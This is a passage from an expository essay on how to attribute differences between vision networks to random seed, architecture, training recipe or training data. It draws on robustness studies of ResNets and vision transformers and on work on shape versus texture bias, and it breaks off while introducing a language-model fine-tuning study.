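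The size of the seed effect depends on the metric. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a study by Picard (2021), in which the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50s trained from 50 seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.1%. The paper's own experiments measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no perturbation up to a given strength changes the prediction. Across ten seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8%, and the best and worst networks were 83% apart. Some of this spread may reflect how easy each network is to verify, so accuracy under an actual attack may vary less. Still, researchers who find that ordinary accuracy is stable across seeds can't assume that robustness is too.

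A ranking can also be stable across seeds. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained robot-control policies on top of four image encoders, with three seeds each. The encoders came out in the same order all three times, which would happen by chance only once in 576 tries. The top two, DINOv2 and VC-1, had average success rates of 29.9% and 27.0%. But DINOv2's worst run (28.22%) fell just below VC-1's best (28.44%), so VC-1 scored higher in one of the nine pairings of their runs. The seeds varied only the policy training, so they don't show how much retraining the encoders would change the results. The encoders also differ in more than architecture, so the stable ranking doesn't identify the cause of the differences in success rate.

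A few seeds are also not enough to show that two networks perform equally well. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares three variants of an image recognition system. Their average accuracies over three seeds are within 0.14 points of one another. The closest two differ by 0.03 points, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1.8 to 1.7 points, and the researchers do not claim that the variants perform equally well.

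### What two copies of one architecture have in common

Activations can vary between seeds even when accuracy does not. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) changed only the initial weights and got networks with similar classification performance but substantially different representations in the middle and higher layers. The early layers vary less. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that a seed study that included AlexNet found consistency above 0.95 (on a scale from 0 to 1) up to the third layer and lower values deeper in the network.

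*Visual perception of liquids* reports a more reassuring result. It trained one architecture 100 times with different initial weights and training orders, and the networks' activations were very similar by CKA, with scores just below 1 in the first layer. The two studies trained their networks on different tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement. CKA also tends to overrate the similarity of early layers. The low STIR scores between seeds show that networks can agree on ordinary images without agreeing as well on changed ones.

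A comparison of architectures needs, as a baseline, pairs of networks that share an architecture. If two ResNet-50s trained from different seeds have a CKA similarity of 0.80 in some layer, and a ResNet-50 and a transformer have 0.78, nearly all of the dissimilarity between the ResNet-50 and the transformer would be there without any change of architecture.

### CAN's ResNet and transformer

Li and colleagues used CAN to compare a ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, here of 16 × 16 pixels, and uses self-attention to combine information from all of them, whereas the convolutional layers in a ResNet combine only neighboring positions. The most noticeable difference in CAN was that, on average, a smaller share of the transformer's neurons responded to each concept, but the share responding to living things, such as animals and fruit,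 was comparable to the ResNet's. Li and colleagues present these as differences between the architectures but add that the findings may prompt further hypotheses and experiments.

The paper describes the ResNet-50 as pre-trained but does not state the training data or recipe for either network. This matters because vision transformers are often trained on much more data than CNNs. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) criticizes an earlier comparison in which the transformers were first trained on ImageNet-21K, while the CNNs were trained only on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet, which is far smaller. If the ViT-B/16 in CAN was also first trained on a larger dataset, its attention to living things may come from its training photographs rather than its architecture. Li and colleagues' own comparison of two ResNet-50s, one trained on natural objects and the other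 on artificial ones, shows that training data can shift concept coverage in this way without changing the architecture.

The two networks also differ in size, with about 86 million parameters in ViT-B/16 and about 25 million in ResNet-50, and Li and colleagues mention that the transformer is more accurate. The comparison uses only one network of each kind and a fixed cutoff for deciding that a neuron detects a concept. The sparser coverage may well be real for these two networks, but attributing it to architecture would require running CAN on several ResNets and transformers of similar size, trained on the same images with recipes as similar as possible.

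### Giving the ResNet a transformer's recipe

Early studies reported that transformers were more robust than CNNs. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these studies compared networks that differed in size and training. They trained a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million parameters, on ImageNet for 100 epochs each. The networks reached accuracies of 76.9% and 76.8%.

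Their clearest result concerns an attack that pastes four small patches of texture onto the picture. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the attacked images correctly and the ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but the training recipe, rather than self-attention, explained the whole 28-point gap. DeiT-S had trained with strong data augmentation, including CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. Adding CutMix to the ResNet's recipe raised its score to 49.1%, and adding a second augmentation, RandAug, raised it to 52.4%. CutMix probably helped because it resembles the attack.

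To compare robustness to attacks that change every pixel slightly, Bai and colleagues trained both networks adversarially. Under a 100-step PGD attack with ε = 4/255, DeiT-S scored 40.32% and the ResNet-50 scored 32.26%. They then replaced the ResNet's activation function, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, with GELU, the smoother function that transformers use. This raised the ResNet's score to 40.27%, nearly equal to the transformer's. They conclude that CNNs can be as robust as transformers if they are trained with transformers' recipes.

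However, an activation function is usually considered part of the architecture, and Hwang and colleagues list it among the 13 architectural components they analyzed. On that view, an architectural difference did cause the gap, and Bai and colleagues identified it as the activation function rather than self-attention. Either way, their evidence against the earlier claim about transformers is the same.

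The third group of tests used unusual images without an attack. ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers find difficult, ImageNet-C adds corruptions such as blur and noise, and Stylized-ImageNet removes local texture while keeping the overall shape. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for ImageNet-C, where it gives error (lower is better).

| Network and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (error) | Stylized-ImageNet |
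|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, recipe of DeiT-S | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |

DeiT-S remains ahead of every version of the ResNet-50. Bai and colleagues conclude that self-attention-like architecture is the key here and that training makes only a subtle difference. The second claim is too strong, because the best training recipe closed more than half of the gap on both ImageNet-C (5.6 of 9.9 points) and Stylized-ImageNet (2.5 of 4.7), though only about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A.

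The remaining difference is still good evidence for an effect of architecture. Bai and colleagues chose the ResNet's best training recipe by its results on these same tests, which favors the ResNet, while they trained DeiT-S with a shortened version of its normal recipe. They also tried knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's output probabilities. A ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-S scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A, against its teacher's 12.2%. With the roles reversed, DeiT-S scored 10.9%, although its ResNet teacher scored 4.5%. Both students scored closer to what their own architecture usually achieves than to their teacher's score.

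Their tables give one value for each network, with no measure of spread across seeds. The 5.9-point gap on ImageNet-A is probably too large to be due to seeds, especially since DeiT networks also led at other sizes. The near tie between 40.27% and 40.32% is less reliable, because another pair of seeds could easily have put the networks a point or more apart.

### A larger benchmark with a different ranking

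In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) compared 49 published architectures. Among models of similar size that had what they call aligned training, transformers were more robust to adversarial attacks, and CNNs were more robust to natural changes such as those in ImageNet-C.

The two studies' ResNets hardly differ. On ImageNet-C, Tang and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 41.4, measured as 100 minus the error, and Bai and colleagues' result converts to 42.1 on the same scale. The disagreement comes from the transformers. Tang and colleagues trained all the networks with a plain recipe without strong augmentation, and ViT-B/16 scored 30.0. When they trained it with the augmentation and other techniques normally used for transformers, it scored 41.5, about the same as the ResNet-50. Using the same plain recipe for every network had removed techniques that matter much more to the transformer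 than to the ResNet.

The plain recipe also reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy on ordinary images, to 66.7%, compared with 76.3% for the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 therefore already led by 9.6 points on ordinary images, and its lead on ImageNet-C was 11.4 points. If the ImageNet-C score is simply the average accuracy on corrupted images, as its size suggests, the corruptions lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 34.9 points and ViT-B/16's by 36.7. With its own recipe, ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 75.1% on ordinary images and lost 33.6 points. The two networks' losses differ by less than two points with either recipe, and which network loses more depends on the recipe.

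The studies of adversarial attacks disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Bai and colleagues also found that, without adversarial training, the transformer did slightly better under a very weak attack with ε = 0.001, scoring 22.1% against 17.8%. At 4/255, both networks scored zero. Tang and colleagues likewise found that DeiT networks did better than ResNeXts, a family of CNNs, under PGD attacks with ε = 0.5/255 but worse with ε = 2/255. The tie Bai and colleagues report is between adversarially trained networks, one of which had a changed activation function.

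The general claim that transformers resist attacks better than CNNs did not hold up. The claim about unusual images held up only for transformers trained with strong augmentation, which do better than ResNets of similar size. Neither study included ConvNeXt, a later CNN that adopts several features of transformers, so this narrower claim may not extend to newer CNNs. More recent researchers, such as Reznik and colleagues in 2026, have not always tried to separate the causes.

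### One recipe for both, or the best recipe for each

It may be impossible to match the training recipes perfectly, because a recipe that suits one architecture can fail badly on another. The table shows how much this mattered in Bai and colleagues' adversarial training, measured by accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack.

| | CNN recipe | Transformer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 32.3% | Training collapses |
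| DeiT-S | 31.9% | 40.3% |

The two networks perform equally well when both are trained with the CNN recipe. They can't be compared under the transformer recipe, which uses a different optimizer, AdamW, because the ResNet-50 could not complete adversarial training with it. When each network is trained with the recipe that suits it, the transformer leads by 8 points. The difference that can be put down to architecture therefore depends on which recipes are used in the comparison.

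Tang and colleagues had the same problem. Their aligned recipe still used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for all the CNNs and AdamW for transformers, because transformer training can fail with SGD. Even among the CNNs, any single optimizer would have favored some networks over others. Switching to AdamW generally made ResNets less robust, while one MobileNetV3, a small CNN, improved from 11.4% to 21.6% under a PGD attack.

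One way to compare architectures is to train both networks with the same recipe, as Tang and colleagues tried to do. This estimates the effect of changing only the architecture, so it suits questions about mechanism, such as whether self-attention itself makes a network less sensitive to blur. But the result applies only to that recipe, and a recipe developed for CNNs will usually favor CNNs. Repeating the comparison with several recipes, including one developed for each architecture, shows how much the result depends on the recipe.

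The other is to tune the recipe for each network with equal effort. This estimates the difference between the best versions of the two architectures that a given amount of tuning can produce. It treats the recipe as a consequence of the architecture, so if only transformers can benefit from AdamW, we credit that benefit to the transformer architecture. An engineer choosing a network needs this comparison. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* argues for a version of it, on the grounds that Bai and colleagues' shortened recipe made DeiT perform well below its potential. Its own comparison keeps each network's standard recipe.

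The standard recipes for two architectures may not be equally well tuned, because researchers may have spent years improving one and months on the other. It would be fairer to give both architectures the same number of trial runs, with comparably wide ranges of learning rates and augmentations, and to choose the best recipe for each without looking at the perturbed test images. The researcher should also decide in advance whether to tune for ordinary accuracy or for robustness, because the ResNet-50 recipe that did best on unusual images in Bai and colleagues' tests lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by 1.2 points.

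The two methods measure different things, so their results can disagree without either being wrong. If a transformer is more robust only when each network is trained with its own recipe, the result supports the claim that transformers can reach higher robustness, but not the claim that self-attention makes networks robust.

### When the effect of architecture depends on the data

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. There is a large interaction in Tang and colleagues' ImageNet-C scores for networks with and without pre-training on ImageNet-21K.

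| | ImageNet only | With ImageNet-21K | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41.4 | 42.7 | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 30.0 | 50.2 | 20.2 |
| ViT-B/16 minus ResNet-50 | −11.4 | 7.5 | |

The transformer is clearly worse without the additional data and clearly better with it. The average of the two differences, about −2, describes neither case. A common explanation is that convolution builds in useful assumptions about images, such as that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, while a transformer must learn more of them from examples. Strong augmentation may partly replace the missing examples. It had a similar effect on MLP-Mixer, another architecture without ordinary convolutions. The augmentation AugMix raised one Mixer's ImageNet-C score from 26.6 to 40.3, but the ResNet-50's only from 41.4 to 44.3.

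When architecture and data interact, one cannot neatly divide a difference between two networks into a part due to each. For example, the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet only (41.4) and the pre-trained ViT-B/16 (50.2) differ by 8.8 points. Changing the architecture first and then the data gives steps of −11.4 and 20.2, while changing the data first gives 1.3 and 7.5. The contribution of the architecture is therefore either −11.4 or 7.5, depending on the order, and there is no reason in the results to prefer either order. One can only report the effect of architecture separately for each dataset.

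The pre-training figures also include the effect of additional training time, and they are reported without the spread across seeds. An interaction of almost 19 points is probably too large to be a seed effect, but it may be partly due to the training recipe.

Architecture can interact with adversarial training in the same way. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered the ordinary accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.3% to 57.8%, but that of ViT-B/16 only from 66.6% to 60.1%. It also made CNNs less robust to the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but transformers slightly more robust. Claims that adversarial training lowers accuracy, or makes networks more sensitive to natural changes, therefore need to specify the architecture.

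### The case for architecture from 69 networks

Hwang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that architecture matters. Their similarity score rises with the rate at which attacks transfer between two networks. Besides the 69 architectures, they compared networks that shared an architecture but differed in seed, in hyperparameters (such as the learning rate) or in what they call the training regime, which covers larger changes such as augmentation or learning without labels. The table gives the average similarity scores, with the corresponding transfer rates in brackets.

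| What differs | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Hyperparameters | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training regime | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across the 69 architectures, the average score was 2.73, or about 15%. Changing the seed or hyperparameters made little difference, changing the regime made a large one, and changing the architecture made the largest. The seed results are particularly useful because they cover 21 ResNet-50s and 16 copies of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, which provides a baseline that most comparisons of architectures lack.

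The score of 2.73 does not isolate architecture, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, because the 69 networks also differ in seed, hyperparameters and parts of their training regimes. For the ResNet-50, the score falls by 0.96 when the networks compared differ in regime rather than only in seed, and by only another 0.54 when they differ in architecture. A good part of the distance between two typical architectures could therefore come from how they were trained. But some of the ResNet-50s had unusual regimes, such as two that learned from billions of unlabeled images, whereas Hwang and colleagues excluded networks with extra training data from the 69. Training probably varies less among the 69, so architecture would account for more of the difference between them.

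A second test uses ensembling, which means averaging the logits of several networks, and requires no attacks. Ensembling helps most when the networks make different mistakes. Hwang and colleagues found that combining different architectures reduced errors considerably more than combining ResNet-50s or copies of ViT-S from different training regimes. This supports the view that different architectures make different mistakes on ordinary images too.

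To find out which components matter, they fitted a statistical model that predicts two networks' similarity from the 13 components. The basic architecture type, such as CNN or transformer, mattered most. The design of the first layer mattered about as much as the activation function and the presence of attention layers. When they grouped the networks by similarity, ConvNeXt was in a group with several transformers, including Swin, which also cuts the picture into 4 × 4 patches in its first layer. Conversely, Tang and colleagues noticed that Swin's robustness resembled that of CNNs more than that of other transformers. Knowing whether a network is a CNN or a transformer is therefore not enough to predict reliably how it will respond.

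The statistical model can't fully separate the effects of components that tend to occur together. All ten networks that Hwang and colleagues classify as transformers use GELU, but only three of the 39 CNNs do. An effect of GELU could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the transformer design. Bai and colleagues uncovered this confusion by changing only the activation function.

Bai and colleagues also built a hybrid, in which the first blocks of a ResNet-18 feed into a small DeiT. It was similar in size to a ResNet-50 and trained with the same recipe, and it beat the ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet but did worse than DeiT-S. This fits their view that self-attention helps with unusual images. But the transformer blocks also use GELU and a different form of normalization, and the only results Bai and colleagues report for the ResNet-50 with GELU are from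 adversarial training. Testing that network on the unusual images, and then replacing its remaining components one at a time, would show how much of the advantage comes from self-attention.

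## When a difference can be put down to training data

To show that training data caused a difference between two networks, researchers can train the same architecture on two datasets, but they still have to rule out the random seed and the training recipe as causes. The recipe is harder to rule out, partly because it is not obvious what counts as data and what counts as recipe.

### What counts as training data

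In a narrow sense, training data are the inputs and labels that exist before training starts, including those for any pre-training. The definition includes labels because networks can learn different things from the same pictures if the labels differ. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on the same set of pictures, each combining one object's shape with another's texture. Some networks learned to name the shape and others the texture, depending on the labels.

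This definition counts augmentation as part of the recipe, because the training program alters each picture only as it loads it. The boundary can look arbitrary, since a network could receive much the same pictures whether they were altered before training or during loading. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, redrew all of ImageNet in the styles of paintings and saved the results before training, so those pictures count as data. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) treats style transfer as a form of augmentation, which puts it in the recipe.

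A wider definition of training data includes everything the network receives during training, in its final form, so augmented images count as data. Hermann and colleagues reason this way when they suggest that people and CNNs may differ mainly in "the data that they see".

Adversarial training also generates new inputs, but they depend on the network. Suppose a researcher records every input that one network receives and trains a second network, from another seed, on the recording. If the recording contains cropped and blurred pictures, the second network gets a normal training run. If it contains attacks, each one targets the first network's weights at that moment, so the second network meets only transferred attacks. The usual formula for adversarial training puts the attack inside the objective:

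minimize over w: the average over (x, y) of max L(w, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here w stands for the network's weights, (x, y) is a stored picture with its label, and δ is the attack. The stored pairs are the same as in ordinary training, and setting ε to zero gives the ordinary objective. Adversarial training is therefore better classed as a change of objective, and so of recipe, even under the wider definition.

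### The cue-conflict test

The best-known claim of this kind is that training on ImageNet makes CNNs recognize objects by texture instead of shape. Geirhos and colleagues first tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture, and the networks did much worse than people. But such pictures also look very different from the training photographs, which could explain the failure, so the researchers made pictures in which shape and texture conflict. One showed a cat with an elephant's skin, and a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%.

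The material was 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 broad categories. Four standard networks had classified all of these correctly, so a network that missed the cat could at least recognize it when nothing conflicted. Style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, combined them into 1,280 test pictures. The score is

shape bias = S / (S + T)

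where S is the number of pictures that a network classifies by shape and T the number it classifies by texture. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet (Perturber's architecture) 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

The formula ignores every answer that matches neither cue. When Hermann and colleagues ran the test, their ResNet-50 chose the shape for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture for 48.4%. The resulting shape bias of 19.5% leaves out the other 40% or so of the pictures, for which the network chose neither.

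Shape bias can rise even if a network hardly improves at recognizing shapes. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far a picture had been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees), then trained a classifier on top of its frozen convolutional layers. Its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for an ordinary network with a classifier trained the same way. But it chose the right shape for 14.2% of the pictures, compared with the ordinary network's 13.5%. Its shape bias was higher mainly because it chose the texture much less often, for 29.8% of the pictures instead of 48.2%. A comparison should report both shares along with the shape bias.

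### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

Stylized-ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which a program has given each picture the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The outlines mostly survive, but the surface patterns no longer carry information about the class. To check this, Geirhos and colleagues used networks that can respond only to patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Such a network reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% when trained and tested on ImageNet, but 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet.

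A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%. The test images came from a different style-transfer algorithm than the training images, so the network could not have relied on the quirks of one algorithm. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the texture bias comes from ImageNet and not from the design of CNNs.

One network with the same architecture reached a shape bias of 81%, which is enough to show that the architecture does not force a network to prefer texture. The evidence that the training pictures caused the change is weaker, because that would require comparing networks that differ only in their training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues' network started from weights trained on ImageNet and trained for 60 more epochs, while the standard network had no additional training. Their network was also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 60.2% against 76.1%.

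### Perturber's dog

Sietzen and colleagues reproduced the texture effect in their rendered scene with a cue-conflict test that has intermediate steps. Moving the texture slider from dog to cat changed the standard model's prediction to a cat breed, but moving the shape slider did not.

The published example shows only the standard model, so it cannot show how the two networks differ. It also cannot establish that texture matters more than shape in general, because nobody knows whether the two sliders make changes of equal size. Dogs and cats have similar outlines, and a full shape morph from a dog to a fire truck might well have changed the model's prediction.

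When the dog's texture was removed, the standard model no longer recognized the dog, while the model fine-tuned on Stylized-ImageNet still predicted a dog breed. The fine-tuned model was also more sensitive to patch shuffling, which breaks up the outline but keeps much of the texture. Its greater sensitivity to shuffling suggests that fine-tuning did not simply make the network more robust to all perturbations.

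The result for the dog without texture could have a simpler explanation. ImageNet has so many dog breeds that a network may predict one by default when it cannot identify the image. Sietzen and colleagues could check this by removing the texture from the fire truck. If the fine-tuned model then predicted a vehicle, it would be using the shape.

It was reasonable for the participant to expect the model trained on painted styles to be vulnerable to blur. Geirhos and colleagues found that blur was the only distortion their network trained on Stylized-ImageNet handled worse than the standard one. They suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail, or that the network relies on sharp edges. The participant's expectation failed in one scene with a different architecture, which is weak evidence against the original finding.

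### The missing control

Perturber's two models share an architecture and starting weights, so neither of those can explain a difference between the models. But besides seeing new pictures, the second model trained for about 90,000 additional steps at a learning rate of 0.003. That amounts to 11.5 million pictures, or nine passes through a dataset of ImageNet's size. Sietzen and colleagues stopped at about the same high training error as for the adversarially trained model, so this model had probably also become much less accurate on ordinary photographs.

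A third model, fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet photographs for the same number of steps with the same settings, would control for the additional training. Sietzen and colleagues do not report one.

| Fine-tuned on | Additional steps | Prediction for the dog without texture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard model) | 0 | Piggy bank |
| Stylized-ImageNet | about 90,000 | A dog breed |
| Ordinary ImageNet | about 90,000 | Unknown |

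If the third model also predicted "piggy bank", the painted pictures would be the likely cause of the change, because additional training alone would not explain it. If it predicted a dog breed, the example would no longer be evidence about training data.

The first outcome seems much more likely, because longer training changed shape bias only a little in another study. Hermann and colleagues tripled the training time of a heavily augmented ResNet-50, from 90 to 270 epochs, and its shape bias rose from 55.2% to 62.2%. That is 7 points, compared with the 59 points that separate Geirhos and colleagues' two networks. However, Hermann and colleagues also found that changing the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) could raise shape bias while lowering accuracy. These settings are part of the recipe under either definition, so a fair control has to match them too.

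Matching the training steps does not control for lost accuracy, but there is some evidence that lower accuracy alone does not produce a preference for shape. Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 trained on rotations had an ImageNet accuracy of 44.4% and a shape bias of 32.3%. Another ResNet-50, trained to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture, had an accuracy of 41.8% and a shape bias of only 14.4%. Both were less accurate than the ordinary network, whose shape bias was between theirs.

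A further control could show whether the networks responded to the loss of useful texture or merely to unnatural pictures. It would paint every class in its own fixed style, so that all dogs of one breed look like the same watercolor. The pictures would be as unnatural as those in Stylized-ImageNet, but their style would identify the class. If a model fine-tuned on them still failed to recognize the dog without texture, then Stylized-ImageNet has its effect because it makes texture uninformative.

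### The same photographs with different augmentation

Hermann and colleagues asked why training on ImageNet leads to a preference for texture. They first confirmed that CNNs can learn shape when the labels depend on it. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of large letters made up of small copies of another letter, where the two cues differ only in scale. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

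They then suspected random cropping, a standard augmentation that cuts out a piece of the picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. A crop of a dog may contain a patch of fur but no complete outline, so texture becomes the more dependable cue. Replacing random crops with central ones raised the shape bias of all four architectures they tested. For ResNet-50, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

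Changes to the appearance of the pictures had a larger effect when combined. Each row below adds one change to those in the rows above it.

| ResNet-50 trained with | Shape bias | Chose shape | Chose texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + color distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
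| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + augmentation applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times the training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Here the networks do get better at shape, choosing it more than three times as often in the last row as in the first. All seven trained on the same ImageNet files, so the difference between them comes from the recipe under the narrow definition and from the data under the wider one. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training dataset are the most important factor, which is correct only if augmented pictures count as part of the dataset. A reader who assumes the narrow definition might spend a great deal on new photographs when changing the crops would have helped.

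Hermann and colleagues also ran the kind of control that Perturber lacks, by matching augmentation and length of training between networks with different objectives. SimCLR trains a network without labels to recognize altered versions of the same picture, using strong color distortion and blur. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for the ordinary network trained with labels. When a network with labels was given the same augmentation and length of training as SimCLR, its shape bias was 40.4%, slightly higher than SimCLR's. The first gap is therefore not good evidence that labels encourage a preference for texture.

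Hermann and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on AlexNet's last convolutional layer to identify either the shape or the texture of the conflicting pictures. The classifiers were 77.9% accurate for shape and 65.6% for texture, even though the network itself mostly answers by texture. Its later layers lose or ignore much of the shape information. Therefore, even if a neuron responds to a dog's outline in both of Perturber's models, the models may not both use the outline to choose a class.

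### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that pictures with conflicting shape and texture force a choice between the two cues, so they instead suppress shape, texture or color and measure how much a network relies on each. By this test, CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and modern training methods or architectures such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers can reduce that reliance considerably.

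The two tests can give different results because they measure different things. In the illustrative example below, each network adds the evidence for a class from texture and shape. It recognizes the object in an ordinary or suppressed picture if the total is above 2.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from texture | 3 | 3 |
| Evidence from shape | 2.5 | 1 |
| Cat with elephant skin | Elephant | Elephant |
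| Cat without texture | Cat (2.5) | Not recognized (1) |
| Cat without shape | Cat (3) | Cat (3) |

Both networks have a shape bias of 0%, because they classify every cue-conflict image by its texture. But only network A still classifies images accurately when texture is suppressed. The cue-conflict test shows which cue has more influence, even if the margin is narrow, while suppressing that cue shows whether the network can classify images without it. Predicting how well a network will classify faded or dirty objects requires the suppression result.

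A network may fail on a picture without texture because the picture is unfamiliar, which is why Geirhos and colleagues used pictures whose shape and texture conflict. A perturbation can also remove more than its name suggests. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region with uniform statistics, such as an expanse of fur. In computer graphics, a texture is the image wrapped around a model's surface, which on a dog probably includes the eyes, nose and mouth, so the texture slider in Perturber may remove local shapes along with the fur.

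Patch shuffling is similarly ambiguous. Sietzen and colleagues take the standard model's success with the shuffled dog to mean that overall shape has little influence. But a piece that contains part of a dog's face keeps its local shape, and the neuron they show responded strongly to such pieces. The example therefore fits Burgert and colleagues' account at least as well as the texture account. In both accounts, standard CNNs depend less than people do on the outline of the whole object.

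Burgert and colleagues also found that networks for ordinary images rely more on shape, those for medical images on color, and those for satellite and aerial images on texture. If each network is tested on images from its own field, these differences could come from the test images as well as the training data. Satellite images, for example, may contain little shape information that any network could use. Testing each network on the other's images would help separate the two causes, where their classes overlap enough to allow it.

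### Two halves of ImageNet

The comparisons so far changed how the pictures looked, but Li and colleagues changed the pictures' subjects by dividing ImageNet's classes between two ResNet-50s. One learned 550 classes of artificial things, such as furniture and cooked food, and the other learned 450 classes of animals, plants and fungi. The researchers trained the networks independently and compared them in CAN.

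The network trained on natural things had a much larger share of neurons for natural concepts than the other network. Its neurons for underwater scenes responded to anemone fish, sea slugs and flatworms, while the other network's responded to snorkels and oxygen masks.

Li and colleagues used one network per dataset, so they could not measure how much the results vary with the random seed. Still, the network trained on natural things has more neurons for natural concepts, and there is no reason to expect a change of seed alone to produce a difference in that direction. This makes the broad result more convincing than a difference of the same size with no obvious connection to the data. Individual neurons, like those for snorkels, are weaker evidence because someone picked them out of a large display.

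The split gave the two networks different labels to predict as well as different pictures. With 550 classes against 450, the first network probably also had about 22% more pictures, and more training steps if both made the same number of passes through their data. Training two networks on random halves of the classes would show how much any such split makes their neurons differ. To separate the effect of the pictures from that of the labels, one could train both networks on all the pictures but give each only one half of the labels, with a single "other" class for the rest.

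This comparison did not perturb any inputs, but the two networks' "sled dog" neurons could be tested that way. Erasing the sled from a picture should lower the activation of a neuron for working dogs and their sleds much more than that of a neuron for huskies in residential areas. This prediction is based on the training data, and confirming it would be stronger evidence than a label on a neuron.

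### Explaining CLIP, and asking which examples matter

CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, keeps its accuracy unusually well when test pictures come from a new source. It differs from ordinary ImageNet classifiers in so many ways that a direct comparison cannot explain why. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang and colleagues examined these differences separately: the size of the training set, the kind of pictures in it, the use of language during training, the use of language at test time, and CLIP's contrastive objective, which trains the network to match each picture with its own caption.

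The effects of captions and pictures are hard to separate because web collections supply both together. Fang and colleagues therefore recovered the original Flickr text for many ImageNet photographs, so that a network could learn from language while still using ImageNet pictures. They conclude that more diverse pictures were the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other factors contributed little or nothing. "Diverse" could mean several things, however. For example, web pictures may simply include more sketches and odd viewpoints like those in the tests.

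*ModelDiff*, by Shah and colleagues, compares two learning algorithms by which training examples influence their predictions. It trains many networks on random subsets of the data to estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the correct class's score on each test picture. It then looks for groups of training examples that affect one algorithm's predictions but not the other's.

If training photographs of huskies in snow strongly influence algorithm A's predictions for other snowy pictures, but not B's, this suggests that A's networks have learned to associate snow with huskies. The training data therefore suggests a perturbation to test: add snow to pictures of other dogs, and compare both algorithms' predictions with and without it to see whether A's networks move towards "husky" more than B's do. Because the influence estimates come from many networks, the result is less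 likely to be due to one random seed, but training that many networks takes a lot of compute.

The method also shows why it can be misleading to ask whether the data or the training recipe caused a difference. Both algorithms may have used the same photographs of huskies in snow. The association between huskies and snow came from those photographs, but only one recipe led the networks to rely on it.

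### Reading fine-tuning data from activations

With language models, researchers have tried to work backwards, from a difference in activations to the data that caused it. Fine-tuning suits this well, because the two models share an architecture and the second started from the first one's weights. Minder and colleagues did it in 2025, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They gave both models random text unrelated to the fine-tuning and calculated the average difference at the first few tokens:

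d = average over texts of (x_B − x_A)

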